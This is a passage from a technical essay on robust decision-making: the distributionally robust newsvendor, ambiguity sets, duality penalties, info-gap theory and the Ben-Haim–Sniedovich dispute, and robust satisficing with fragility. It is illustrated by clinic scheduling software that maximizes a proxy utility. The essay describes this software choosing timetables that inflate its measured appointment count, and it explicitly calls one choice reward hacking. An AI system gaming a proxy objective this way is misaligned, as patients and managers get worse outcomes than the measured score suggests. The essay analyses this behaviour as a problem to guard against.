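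No real clinic faces demand like that, and critics have objected that the rule guards against absurd cases by doing worse in likely ones. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, reply that the order matters in practice, not the distribution behind it. If demand were normal, the best order would be 59.1 doses, almost the same as Scarf's. The two orders differ more at very high and very low margins. When η is 0.99, Scarf's order is 85 doses and the normal model's is 66, and when η is 0.01, Scarf's is zero and the normal model's is 34. Das and colleagues show that Scarf's orders are exactly optimal for a heavy-tailed distribution with infinite variance. In their simulations at high margins, robust orders also do better than orders tuned to a standard distribution once a small amount of heavy-tailed demand is mixed into it.

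This is a good defence of the rule when shortages are expensive, but a weaker one when margins are low. For example, if demand is exponential with a mean of 50 and η is 0.45, the best order is 30 doses, but Scarf's rule is to order none.

### Three families of ambiguity set

Scarf's set is a *moment set*. In general, such a set contains every distribution whose averages of some chosen functions *g* fall in a permitted region F:

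{ P : E_P[*g*(*z*)] ∈ F }.

Scarf fixed the averages of *z* and *z*². Since nobody knows these exactly, Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye allowed for errors in 2010. For a single uncertain quantity with sample mean *m* and sample variance *s*², their conditions are

(E_P[*z*] − *m*)² ≤ γ₁*s*² and E_P[(*z* − *m*)²] ≤ γ₂*s*²,

and the analyst picks γ₁ and γ₂ so that the set contains the true distribution with the desired confidence. A moment set leaves out everything else in the data. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, find it a "curious assumption" that a decision maker knows certain moments exactly and nothing more. The loss of information is permanent, too. Even with unlimited data, a moment set need not lead to the option that is truly best, as Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*,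 note.

An *f-divergence set* starts from a nominal model *q*. This is usually the *empirical distribution*, which gives each of the *n* past observations a probability of 1/*n*. The set contains every distribution *p* with

D(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *q*(*z*) · *f*(*p*(*z*)/*q*(*z*)) ≤ *r*,

where *f* is a convex function with *f*(1) = 0 and *r* is the radius. Setting *f*(*t*) = *t* log *t* − *t* + 1 gives KL divergence, and *f*(*t*) = (*t* − 1)² gives chi-squared. As *r* shrinks to zero the set shrinks to the nominal model, so an analyst can tighten it as data accumulate.

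Every distribution in a KL or chi-squared set gives probability zero to any event that has probability zero under the nominal model. If *q*(*z*) = 0, any positive *p*(*z*) makes the divergence infinite, so enlarging the radius doesn't add such events. A clinic whose nominal model includes only recorded days, the busiest of which brought 30 walk-ins, would never prepare for 60. Some divergences, such as total variation, with *f*(*t*) = |*t* − 1|/2, do allow these events positive probability, but Kuhn and colleagues observe that most work on total variation sets adds a condition that excludes them.

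Divergences also ignore how far apart two outcomes are. Gao and Kleywegt illustrate this by comparing how often each shade of grey occurs in a photograph, a low-contrast copy of it, and a version too dark to make out. The KL divergence from the copy is 5.05 for the true photograph but only 2.33 for the dark version. Any KL set around the copy that is large enough to contain the true photograph therefore also contains the dark version.

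*Wasserstein sets* measure distance between outcomes directly. Picture two distributions as piles of sand. The Wasserstein distance is the least work that turns one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand times the distance it travels:

W(P, Q) = min E‖*z* − *z*′‖,

with the minimum over all joint distributions in which *z* follows P and *z*′ follows Q. On this measure the true photograph lies 30.7 from the copy and the dark version 84.0. Probability can move to any possible value, where a KL set only reweights recorded ones, a contrast that *Certified High-Dimensional Wasserstein Robust Portfolio Optimization* (2026) draws for stock returns. If the clinic uses a radius of one patient, an adversary can move up to 1/30 of the probability from days with 30 walk-ins to days with 60.

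The user has to choose how to measure the distance between outcomes, however, and that choice determines which surprises count as large. The method also fails if losses grow faster than distance. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) gives an example in which *z* is certainly 0 under the nominal model and the loss is *z*². Moving a probability of ε/ρ from 0 to ρ requires a radius of ε and produces an expected loss of ερ. Since ρ can be arbitrarily large, the worst-case expected loss is infinite for every positive radius.

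### How the worst case becomes a penalty

A Wasserstein set contains infinitely many distributions, so a computer can't check them one by one, but a technique called *duality* makes the search manageable. For an option with utility u(*z*) and *n* recorded past values *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ, the adversary moves the recorded values to lower the average utility, and the average distance moved may not exceed ε.

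1. Describe what the adversary does as a transport plan. It takes the probability 1/*n* at each *z*ᵢ and spreads it over new values according to some distribution Qᵢ. It minimizes (1/*n*) Σ E[u(*z*)], where *z* follows Qᵢ in the *i*-th term, while keeping (1/*n*) Σ E|*z* − *z*ᵢ| at or below ε.
2. Replace the budget with a price. The adversary may now move probability as far as it likes, but each unit of distance adds λ to the total it is trying to minimize, and it gets λε back at the start. A plan within the old budget costs no more than the refund, so the new minimum can't exceed the old one. Every price λ ≥ 0 therefore gives a lower bound on the worst case.
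3. Treat each observation separately, since no shared budget connects them any more. Spreading probability over several destinations is never better for the adversary than using the best one, so the bound is (1/*n*) Σ min over *z* of [u(*z*) + λ|*z* − *z*ᵢ|] − λε.
4. Choose the λ that makes this bound as high as possible. Gao and Kleywegt prove that the highest bound equals the worst case exactly, for any nominal distribution, as long as u takes the lower value wherever it jumps.

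The search over distributions has become a search over one number, λ, and one destination for each observation.

Suppose u never changes by more than L per unit of distance. When λ = L, the adversary gains nothing by moving probability, so the bound is the average of u over the record minus Lε. If u is linear and *z* can take any value, this bound is the exact worst case, because for any smaller λ the adversary would move probability infinitely far. For example, if each additional walk-in lowers a timetable's utility by 2 points and its average utility over the record is 70, a radius of 3 patients reduces its score to 64.

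With several uncertain quantities, L becomes a norm (a measure of overall size) of the weights the option places on them, so the agent penalizes options with large weights. *Decision-dependent distributionally robust standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) derives a similar result for minimizing a quadratic function, where the worst case adds the radius times the squared length of the decision vector. Statisticians had long added penalties of this kind to their models to prevent overfitting, and their link to worst-case optimization is one explanation of why they work.

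A chi-squared set leads to a different penalty. Write ū for the option's average utility under *q*. The adversary changes that average by

E_p[u] − ū = E_q[(*p*/*q* − 1)(u − ū)].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side can't fall below minus the square root of E_q[(*p*/*q* − 1)²] times the variance of u. The first factor is the chi-squared divergence, which is at most *r*, so the worst case is

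ū − √(*r* · Var(u)),

provided that the reweighting that achieves it doesn't make any probability negative. The earlier 75-or-50 timetable has a mean of 70 and a variance of 100. With *r* = 0.25 its score is 65, and the worst distribution raises the chance of illness from 20 to 40 percent. A timetable that scores 66 every day would beat it. By choosing that one, the clinic would give up 4 points of expected value if its original estimate was right.

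Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016) prove in *Statistics of Robust Optimization* that every smooth f-divergence gives the same variance penalty when the radius is small, once *f* is scaled so that its second derivative at 1 is 2. Hansen and Sargent's multiplier preferences start with a KL penalty instead of a KL limit. Some penalties on an agent's reward also implicitly include an adversary.

### What the data guarantee

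The simplest guarantee comes from making the set large enough to contain the truth. If it does, the true expected utility of the chosen option can't be lower than the worst case over the set. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn turn this into a promise about finite data. They assume that the *n* observations are independent draws from the true distribution, and that the distribution has *light tails*, meaning that extreme values are exponentially rare. With *m* uncertain quantities, the chance that the truth lies outside a Wasserstein set of radius ε ≤ 1 is then at most

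*c*₁ exp(−*c*₂*n*ε^max(*m*,2)),

where the constants depend on *m* and on the tails. (The case *m* = 2 needs a slightly different formula.) For a chance of error β, solving for the radius gives

ε = (log(*c*₁/β) / (*c*₂*n*))^(1/max(*m*,2)),

once *n* is large enough to bring ε down to 1. With probability at least 1 − β, the option that the agent selects will then do at least as well on average as its worst-case score. This holds after selection, which is just where the optimizer's curse defeats a plain average.

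The data needed to shrink the radius grows quickly with the number of uncertain quantities. Halving the radius takes eight times as much data for three quantities and 1,024 times as much for ten. *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control* (2026) finds the same scaling for controllers that steer a physical system. When the radius is small, the extra true cost of a robust controller grows at most in proportion to it, so halving that bound in a high-dimensional system takes many times more data. A better proof can't remove the problem for sets of this kind because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the expected Wasserstein distance between a continuous true distribution and the observed data can't shrink faster than *n*^(−1/*m*), where *n* is the number of observations and *m* is the number of uncertain quantities.

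Duchi and colleagues avoid the dependence on dimension by no longer requiring the set to contain the true distribution. A KL set around a finite record could never meet that requirement for a continuous quantity anyway, because it contains only distributions over the recorded values. They instead study how well the worst-case score bounds the expected utility of the best available option. With a radius of ρ/*n*, where ρ is a quantile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, the probability that the bound holds approaches the intended level as *n* grows. For 95 percent confidence in a lower bound, ρ is 2.71. If a timetable's utility has a standard deviation of 10, the penalty is 1.6 points after 100 days and 0.16 after 10,000, however many quantities are uncertain. The penalty shrinks at the *parametric rate*, 1/√*n*, as does the error in an ordinary average.

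The faster rate requires utilities with finite variance and a family of options that isn't too complicated. It holds in the limit of large samples, so it may be inaccurate when there is little data. Liu and colleagues study a stricter guarantee, that the chance of overrating any option at all falls exponentially as data accumulate. They prove that a KL set provides this guarantee with the least possible caution when there are finitely many outcomes. For infinitely many outcomes, they construct a case in which the KL set fails, and they fix this by combining KL divergence with a small Wasserstein distance.

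### Choosing the radius

Few practitioners use the radius from the Wasserstein formula, which *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) also takes as its starting point. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn themselves call it too conservative, because the constants are loose, the worst-case score can be a valid bound even when the truth lies outside the set, and the formula doesn't depend on the observed values. They recommend cross-validation, which fits the decision on part of the record, tests it on the rest, and keeps the radius that does best. The guarantee may not hold at that radius. In an experiment with linear models, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) therefore tracks three radii as the record grows: the cross-validated radius, the one with the lowest loss on new data, and the smallest one whose bound holds in at least 95 percent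 of trials.

All of this assumes that tomorrow's data come from the same distribution as yesterday's. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, ask what happens when they don't. Suppose the new distribution lies a Wasserstein distance Δ from the old one. Their bound on the agent's excess loss is, in essence,

The expression is the sum of L · max(Δ − *r*, 0), a penalty that grows with *r*, and a term that covers sampling error and the gap between the best results possible before and after the shift.

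If walk-in numbers shift by 5 patients and the radius is 3, the agent is unprotected against the last 2. A radius of 20 covers the whole shift, but the agent gives up expected value to guard against a shift 15 patients larger than the one that occurs. Most earlier guarantees required the radius to shrink to zero as data accumulate. In Li and colleagues' view, this made the method more a remedy for overfitting than a defence against a changed world.

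Cross-validation can't find the right radius for a shift, because the held-out days come from the old distribution. Without some knowledge of the shift, reliable learning is in general impossible. In Li and colleagues' comparison, distributionally robust optimization does well when the size of the shift is known but its direction is not. When the direction is known but the size is badly underestimated, an alternative that starts from a target instead of a radius can do better.

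### An adversary that changes the utility function

The clinic's software can apply the same machinery to its objective by treating V1, V2 and V3 as the possible values of *z*. Its nominal model says that V1 is certainly the true utility. Let an adversary move a weight *h* from V1 to whichever rival is worst for the option in question. An option's score is then

(1 − *h*) · V1(*a*) + *h* · min(V2(*a*), V3(*a*)).

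This is the total variation set of radius *h*. It has the same form as a model the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964 for data in which an unknown source has contaminated a fraction *h* of the observations.

| Option | Worst rival | Score | *h* = 0.1 | *h* = 0.3 | *h* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | V2 | 100 − 300*h* | **70** | 10 | −80 |
| B | V3 | 70 − 50*h* | 65 | **55** | 40 |
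| C | V3 | 50 − 10*h* | 49 | 47 | **44** |
| D | V2 | 40 − 2*h* | 39.8 | 39.4 | 38.8 |

The software chooses A when *h* is below 0.12, B from 0.12 to 0.5, and C above 0.5. It never chooses D. A moderate *h* avoids the disaster with A, but not every bad result. If the managers care about speed, B is worth 20, compared with 37 for the receptionists. B also has a higher count than the receptionists achieve, so this is reward hacking in the strict sense. C does better than the receptionists on both health and speed, but the software chooses it only if the clinic allows for a probability above one half that its own objective is wrong.

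The choice depends on the shape of the set as well as its size. A KL or chi-squared set around "V1 for certain" contains only that distribution, so the software would choose A at any radius. For the radius to affect the choice, the clinic would first have to give the rivals some weight in the nominal model. If it gives each of them 1 percent, a chi-squared set leads to B once the radius exceeds about 1.27, where the adversary raises V2's weight to 12 percent.

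A Wasserstein set needs a distance between utility functions. An obvious candidate is the largest difference between the scores they give to any option. By that measure, V3 is only 50 from V1, but V2 is 300 away because it scores A as a disaster. The
 size of that disaster means the adversary can put very little weight on V2, so the software keeps choosing A until the radius reaches 60.

The adversary can shift weight among the utility functions on its list but can't add one, so none of these sets would have helped if nobody had thought of V2. With V3 as the only rival, A would score 100 − 40*h*, the highest score at every *h* from 0 to 1.

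The statistical guarantees don't carry over either. They require repeated draws of the uncertain quantity, and the clinic has hundreds of recorded days but no sample of true utilities. Gao and Kleywegt mention problems in which an event happens once or not at all, so there is no true underlying distribution to speak of. The identity of the true utility is such a case, so no quantile or concentration bound can supply *h*. Cross-validation can't supply it either, because the software would score the held-out days by V1, and an *h* of zero would score best.

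More data can even make the problem worse, because as the record of ordinary states grows, the radius shrinks and each option's worst-case score approaches its true expected proxy utility. The software could then certify, at any desired confidence level, that timetable A completes 100 appointments a day.

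## Info-gap robust satisficing and the dispute over it

The clinic had no way to find a value for *h*, the weight that an adversary may move away from V1. *Info-gap decision theory*, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed at the Technion in Haifa, makes *h* an output of the analysis instead of an input. The agent states the lowest result it would accept, then picks the option that can tolerate the largest error in the model and still achieve that result. Ben-Haim calls this *robust satisficing*, after Herbert Simon's word for choosing something good enough instead of the best. Engineers, economists and conservation biologists have used the theory. Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher at the University of Melbourne, has campaigned against it since 2006.

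### How much error an option can tolerate

In *Info-Gap Economics*, Ben-Haim (2008) builds an analysis from three parts. The *system model* gives the utility u(*a*, *z*) of each option *a* for each value of an uncertain quantity *z*. The *info-gap model* represents the uncertainty by a family of sets Z(*h*), one for each *horizon of uncertainty* *h* ≥ 0. Z(0) contains only the best estimate of *z*, and each set contains every set with a smaller *h*. The model assigns no probabilities, so a value near the edge of a set need not be less likely than one near the centre. The *performance threshold* *t* is the lowest acceptable utility.

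The *robustness* of an option is the largest horizon at which it is still certain to reach the threshold:

ĥ(*a*, *t*) = max { *h* : min u(*a*, *z*) ≥ *t* }, with the minimum over all *z* in Z(*h*).

An option that misses the threshold even if the best estimate is correct has a robustness of 0. The agent picks the option with the largest ĥ, so it maximizes robustness rather than the predicted outcome.

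The earlier 75-or-50 timetable has an expected score of 70 at a 0.2 chance of illness. Here Z(*h*) contains every chance of illness within *h* of 0.2. If the clinic needs an expected score of at least 65, the timetable is acceptable until the chance of illness exceeds 0.4, so its robustness is 0.2.

*Opportuneness* concerns errors in the agent's favour. It is the smallest horizon at which a windfall *w*, better than the prediction, becomes possible:

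β̂(*a*, *w*) = min { *h* : max u(*a*, *z*) ≥ *w* }, with the maximum over all *z* in Z(*h*).

The same timetable would score 72 if the chance of illness were 0.12, so its opportuneness is 0.08. A smaller number is better. Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, suggests using opportuneness to break ties between equally robust options, or giving up a little robustness when that makes a windfall much easier to reach.

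### Crossing curves

The weight-shifting sets from distributionally robust optimization also serve as an info-gap model of the clinic's objective, with V1 as the best estimate and *h* as the horizon. Each timetable's lowest score falls in a straight line as *h* grows, and its robustness is

ĥ(*a*, *t*) = (V1(*a*) − *t*) / *s*(*a*),

where *s*(*a*) is the number of points the timetable loses when all the weight moves: 300 for A, 50 for B, 10 for C and 2 for D. Negative values count as 0, and robustness stops at 1 because there is no more weight to move.

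| Threshold | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | **0.07** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.13 | **0.20** | 0 | 0 |
| 48 | 0.17 | **0.44** | 0.20 | 0 |
| 42 | 0.19 | 0.56 | **0.80** | 0 |
| 38 | 0.21 | 0.64 | **1** | **1** |

On a graph of robustness against the threshold, the lines for A and B cross at 64 and those for B and C cross at 45. A is the most robust timetable for thresholds above 64, B between 45 and 64, and C below 45. D ties with C at 38 and below, and B joins the tie at 20. Ben-Haim proves for a class of linear models that two such curves cross exactly when the option with the better prediction is also more sensitive to error. C and D also meet this condition, but their lines would cross at a horizon of 1.25, which is out of range.

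When curves cross, the better option depends on what the agent needs. Ben-Haim's main illustration is the *innovation dilemma*, a choice between a familiar technology and a new one that looks better but is much less certain. The agent should keep the familiar technology if it reliably meets the need, and switch to the new one if the familiar one clearly doesn't.

Sprenger (2012), in *Environmental Risk Analysis*, describes a case from conservation biology. In 1987, scientists compared three ways of saving the Sumatran rhino: moving the animals, creating a new reserve, and breeding them in captivity. In a simplified version of their table, captive breeding has an expected utility of about 0.16, and the other two about 0.09. Policy makers adopted captive breeding, with disastrous results. A later info-gap analysis let the estimated probabilities and utilities vary, and found that captive breeding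 was superior only when the uncertainty was small. With more uncertainty, a new reserve became the better choice. The case illustrates the method but is a weak test of it, because the analysts already knew how the breeding programme had ended.

Every robustness curve reaches zero at the option's own predicted score. In *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, Ben-Haim takes this to show that satisficing is more robust than optimizing, because an agent that aims for the predicted optimum has no margin for error. The result is a useful warning against promising the predicted score. The clinic can't count on 100 from A, since moving any weight brings the score below that. But it can't count on 70 from B or 50 from C either, so the result doesn't single out the maximizer's option as fragile. For thresholds above 64, the maximizer's choice is the most robust one available.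 The result also assumes, as Ben-Haim notes in a footnote, that more uncertainty can always make the outcome worse. This assumption fails for a timetable that scores 100 in every state, which remains fully robust at a threshold of 100.

### Maximin, the radius of stability and locality

In his main book on info-gap theory, Ben-Haim calls it "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". Sniedovich (2010), in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory*, replies with theorems that the theory's robustness model is an instance of Wald's maximin, that this instance is the same as an older concept called the *radius of stability*, and that the model is local and therefore unsuitable for severe uncertainty.

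The maximin proof in Sniedovich's *Review 2-2022* (2022) redefines the agent's choice as a pair, a timetable *a* and a horizon *h*. An adversary then picks the worst *z* from Z(*h*). The agent receives *h* if u(*a*, *z*) ≥ *t* and nothing otherwise. At a threshold of 48, the pair (B, 0.44) has a worst-case payoff of 0.44, but (B, 0.45) has one of 0 because the adversary can push B below 48. The maximin pair is the info-gap choice and its robustness. Sniedovich writes the threshold as a constraint that must hold for every *z* in Z(*h*), which gives the same answer.

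The radius of stability is the size of the largest neighbourhood around a given point in which a system remains stable. Sniedovich dates the concept to about 1962 and cites its use in numerical analysis and control engineering, where it measures how large a disturbance a system can withstand. If a value of *z* counts as stable for an option *a* when u(*a*, *z*) ≥ *t*, then the option's radius of stability is its info-gap robustness.

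Both proofs are short and correct, and they refute the claim of radical novelty. They don't show that the theory recommends bad choices, since an old rule can still be sound. The locality objection is more serious. The agent computes robustness by enlarging the set around its estimate until the set first includes a failure, so nothing beyond that point affects the result.

Suppose the clinic expects 20 walk-ins. A lean timetable gives acceptable results with 15 to 25, and a timetable with an extra nurse does so with 17 to 60. The lean timetable has a robustness of 5 and the other only 3, so an info-gap agent prefers the lean one, although it fails in most of the range the other handles. Sniedovich calls the unexamined region the "No-man's Land" of the analysis. Under severe uncertainty, there is no reason to think the true value is close to the estimate, and Sniedovich's *Frequently Asked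 Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* compares the procedure to feeding a rumour into a model and calling the output robust.

The same thing happens with the clinic's objective. At a threshold of 48, B has a robustness of 0.44 and C only 0.20, so the rule prefers B, even though B can fall to 20 and C never falls below 40. C ranks lower because it starts only 2 points above the threshold, and the rule treats a score of 47 as the same failure as a score of 20. *Fragility*, a measure from later work on robust satisficing, accounts for how quickly the shortfall grows with the error.

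### Ben-Haim's replies

Ben-Haim (2010) denies that the analysis is local, because an info-gap model contains sets for every horizon and these usually expand without limit. This describes the model correctly but doesn't answer the objection, because an option's robustness depends only on what happens up to the first failure. If the extra nurse's timetable could cope with 600 walk-ins instead of 60, its robustness would still be 3.

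A better defence is that the full curve shows a manager the robustness of B and C at every threshold. The manager will notice that C can guarantee 40 at any horizon and B can't, and may decide that a threshold of 48 was too demanding. For the four timetables, the curves contain everything a worst-case analysis at every horizon would reveal. But an agent that fixes one threshold and picks the most robust option discards this information.

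Sniedovich (2012) repeated the objection in *Fooled by Local Robustness*. Ben-Haim replied in the same issue of *Risk Analysis* that a large robustness justifies confidence over a wide range of errors and a small one only near the model, and that analysts must judge for themselves what counts as large. This is a reasonable account of what robustness means, but the judgment depends on some idea of how wrong the model could be. An analyst with no such idea can't tell whether a robustness of 0.44 is large, and has little reason to prefer it to 0.20.

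Ben-Haim also argues that maximin requires a meaningful worst case and info-gap does not. For example, scientists who disagree about climate models may be unable to bound the models' errors, yet a government may know what level of damage it can't accept. Sniedovich objects that an unbounded set can have a worst case, and gives the function *s*² + *sx* − *x*², where an agent choosing *x* and an adversary choosing *s* both end up at 0. The example is correct, but Ben-Haim claims only that such sets *usually* have no worst case. If the damage grows without limit as the error grows, every option has the same infinitely bad worst case, and plain maximin over the whole range can't rank them. An agent who can justify a limit on acceptable damage but not a bound on the error then has a practical reason to use info-gap.

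The remaining reply is that the two rules lead to different choices. Suppose the clinic believes that up to 0.6 of the weight could be misplaced. Maximin at that horizon picks C, which guarantees 44, over B, which guarantees 40. If the clinic needs 48, neither is certain to reach it, and an info-gap agent picks B because B reaches 48 over a wider range of errors. Ben-Haim concedes what he calls a *modeller's equivalence*, meaning that an observer could explain the choice of B as maximin with a horizon of 0.44. But the agent can't adjust its beliefs about the horizon just to make the answer acceptable.

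Ben-Haim and Sniedovich are both right, because Ben-Haim is comparing info-gap with maximin over scores at a fixed horizon, and Sniedovich's theorem concerns maximin over pairs of options and horizons. Which rule the clinic should use depends on whether the size of a shortfall below the threshold matters. A foraging animal that misses its minimum energy intake dies, however small the shortfall. For the clinic's patients, 44 is better than 40, but the info-gap agent accepts the lower guarantee because of a threshold that someone set at 48.

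### Robustness and the chance of success

The objection about locality would lose much of its force if the more robust option were also the one more likely to succeed. Ben-Haim's *proxy theorems* state when this is so. Let P(*a*, *t*) be the unknown probability that option *a* reaches the threshold. Robustness is a proxy for this probability when

ĥ(*a*, *t*) > ĥ(*b*, *t*) if and only if P(*a*, *t*) > P(*b*, *t*).

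An agent could then pick the option with the best chance of success without knowing any probabilities.

The general theorem assumes that *z* is a single number, that utility never changes direction as *z* increases, that the sets grow without jumps, and that both options have positive and finite robustness. Under these conditions, robustness is a proxy exactly when the sets and the true probabilities are *coherent*. When high values of *z* are harmful, each option fails above some critical value. Coherence then requires that the option more likely to stay below its critical value also has the larger gap between that value and the upper edge of its set. This must hold both when the sets are sized to the first option's robustness and when they are sized to the second's.

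Coherence is automatic if neither the sets nor the probabilities depend on the option. Suppose one timetable fails above 25 walk-ins and another above 30. With an estimate of 20, their robustness is 5 and 10, and the second is at least as likely to succeed whatever the distribution. But the second timetable succeeds on every day the first does, so the clinic could have seen that it was safer without any theory of robustness.

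A more interesting case involves options whose results follow distributions of the same shape, with different means and spreads. If an option's utility is normal with mean *m* and standard deviation σ, and its set at horizon *h* runs from *m* − *h*σ to *m* + *h*σ, then

ĥ = (*m* − *t*)/σ and P = Φ(ĥ),

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. With a threshold of 45, an option with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 20 has a robustness of 1.25 and an 89 percent chance of success. One with a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 5 has a robustness of 2 and a 98 percent chance. The agent doesn't need to know that the distribution is normal. It does need the right means and the right relative spreads, which is a good deal of probabilistic information to have under deep uncertainty.

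Ben-Haim acknowledges that proxy theorems require strict conditions and that robustness is usually not a proxy when an option can fail in two directions. At the clinic, for example, if 30 to 40 walk-in patients usually turn up, the timetable with the extra nurse nearly always succeeds, while the more robust lean timetable nearly always fails.

Sniedovich goes further and argues that a theory without likelihoods can't rank options by likelihood except in trivial cases. He quotes Ben-Haim's own 1994 warning that the size of the tolerated error "has no connotation of likelihood". Sniedovich's claim is too strong, because the normal case isn't trivial, but in that case the probabilistic information enters through the shape of the sets. Ben-Haim argues that selection can give agents coherent sets without their knowing the probabilities, because animals and investors with coherent models survive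 more often, even if they don't know why. This could work for an animal that forages every day and starves if it gets things wrong, but somebody who faces a new kind of decision once can't rely on it.

For the clinic's objective, the proxy property fails outright. Suppose one of the three utilities is right and the threshold is 48. B and C reach 48 only if V1 is right, so they have the same chance of success despite their different robustness. A reaches it under both V1 and V3, so no timetable is more likely to succeed than A, even though A is less robust than B or C. The mismatch helps the clinic here, because an agent that maximized its chance of reaching 48 would choose A and risk −200.

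### Outside assessments and later exchanges

Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013), in *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory*, reviewed how ecologists had used the theory. They advised against treating it as a default under severe uncertainty and listed four concerns: results depend on the initial estimate, the analysis is local, analysts choose the form of the error model arbitrarily, and they bring in notions of plausibility that the theory officially excludes. They also found that ecologists had applied the theory almost exclusively to uncertain parameters. Most applications left out dependence between parameters and errors in the model's structure, both of which can be just as severe.

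The error model is arbitrary, yet it can change which timetable the clinic chooses. Suppose an analyst finds V2 far-fetched and, at horizon *h*, lets the adversary move either a weight of *h* to V3 or a weight of *h*/10 to V2. A's lowest score is then 100 − 40*h*, which never falls below 60. At a threshold of 48, A becomes the most robust timetable, with a robustness of 1. This error model includes an unstated judgment about plausibility, which has removed the protection against the disaster.

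Sprenger views info-gap more favourably, as an improvement on naive expected utility, because it builds concern about errors into the analysis and works directly with the best available scientific model. But he agrees that its robustness is local, and that maximizing the horizon around an estimate would be clearly inadequate if the estimate were grossly mistaken. A 2009 report for the British government's environment department, which Sniedovich quotes, contains a similar criticism of info-gap studies of flood risk.

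The exchanges since then have mostly restated these positions. The ecologists Mark Burgman and Helen Regan defended the theory in a letter that the Technion's *Foundations and Philosophy* page lists as *Information-gap decision theory fills a gap in ecological applications*. Sniedovich (2014), in *Response to burgman and regan*, answered that maximin and the radius of stability had filled any such gap decades earlier. In a 2019 textbook chapter, Ben-Haim wrote that worst-case methods can involve needless sacrifices and focus on events too rare to be well understood. Sniedovich replied in a 2022 review that if info-gap is a maximin model, both criticisms apply to it too. That follows only in part. An info-gap agent with a demanding threshold guards against a small range of errors, and because it has less protection, it may give up less than an agent that prepares for the worst case of a wide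 range.

### When the estimate is the proxy utility

If the clinic's software applies info-gap only to uncertain states and scores every outcome by V1, timetable A has unlimited robustness at any threshold up to 100. Similarly, no ambiguity set over states could lower its worst-case score.

The clinic could instead allow for errors in the V1 scores themselves. In one simple info-gap model, each score may be off by up to *h* points. A timetable's robustness is then V1(*a*) − *t*, so A is the most robust because it has the highest V1. In another common model, each score may be off by up to a fraction *h* of its value. Robustness is then 1 − *t*/V1(*a*), and A is again the most robust at every threshold between 0 and 100. Another timetable can be more robust only if the error model treats A's score as much less reliable than the others, and nothing in V1 indicates that it is.

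The rhino analysis did vary the utilities, but its utility function measured the chance of extinction. The analysts doubted how well each plan would protect the animals but took survival as the goal, so the case offers little evidence about a misspecified objective.

Listing V2 and V3 as rivals gives the info-gap agent a reason to avoid A, as long as the threshold is below 64. How much protection the clinic gets then depends on the threshold. An obvious choice is the receptionists' average count, 51.3, since a new system should do at least as well as the old one. At that threshold, B is the most robust timetable, with a robustness of 0.37, and C has no robustness because its count is only 50. But B does worse than the receptionists on speed. For the agent to choose C, the clinic must set the threshold below 45 and accept a lower count than the receptionists achieved, even though the count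 is the only thing the software can measure.

The list of rivals also removes Ben-Haim's main reason for preferring info-gap to maximin, because the horizon can't exceed 1 and the table gives the worst case for every timetable. Maximin picks C without needing a threshold.

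## Robust satisficing with a target, and whether good enough is a sound standard

At a threshold of 48, an info-gap agent picks timetable B over C because B can absorb a larger error before it first fails, even though C never fails by much. *Robust Satisficing* (Long, Sim and Zhou, 2023) proposes a rule that accounts for the size of the failure. The agent again names a result it would accept, now called the *target*, and picks the option whose expected utility drops below the target most slowly as the true distribution moves away from the nominal model.

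### Fragility

The *fragility* of an option *a* at a target *t* is

k(*a*, *t*) = min { *k* ≥ 0 : E_P[u(*a*, *z*)] ≥ *t* − *k* · d(P, *q*) for every distribution P },

where *q* is the nominal model and d(P, *q*) is a distance between distributions, usually the Wasserstein distance. The agent picks the option with the smallest fragility. A fragility of 2 means that the expected utility never falls below the target by more than 2 points per unit of distance. Since the distance is zero when P = *q*, the option must reach the target if the nominal model is correct. If it doesn't, no *k* is large enough and its fragility is infinite.

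For the clinic, let the nominal model again be "V1 for certain", and let the distance be the weight *h* that an adversary moves to the rival utilities. An option that starts at or above the target has its largest shortfall per unit of weight when all the weight has moved. Its fragility is therefore the target minus its score under the worse of the two rivals, or 0 if that is negative. At a target of 48:

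| Option | V1 | Score under worst rival | Info-gap robustness | Fragility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −200 | 0.17 | 248 |
| B | 70 | 20 | **0.44** | 28 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 0.20 | **8** |
| D | 40 | 38 | 0 | infinite |

The rule picks C. In this example it amounts to maximin among the timetables that complete at least 48 appointments.

That entry requirement is strict. If the clinic sets the target at the receptionists' average count of 51.3, C misses it by 1.3 appointments and is excluded. The rule then picks B, which has a fragility of 31.3 and was also info-gap's choice.

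### A target instead of a radius

On this menu, all three rules move from A to B to C as the clinic asks for more protection. Long and colleagues' rule switches at targets of 70 and 50, compared with 64 and 45 for info-gap. The practical difference is which number the clinic sets. Under distributionally robust optimization, it sets how much weight the adversary may move, and the software finds the best score it can guarantee, while under both satisficing rules it sets the score it needs. A manager can more easily defend a number of appointments than a distance between distributions.

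The calculations are also closely related. In distributionally robust optimization with a Wasserstein set, the adversary pays a price λ for each unit of distance and gets the cost of its budget back at the start. Without that refund, an option satisfies the inequality for a given *k* exactly when

(1/*n*) Σ min over *z* of [u(*a*, *z*) + *k*|*z* − *z*ᵢ|] ≥ *t*.

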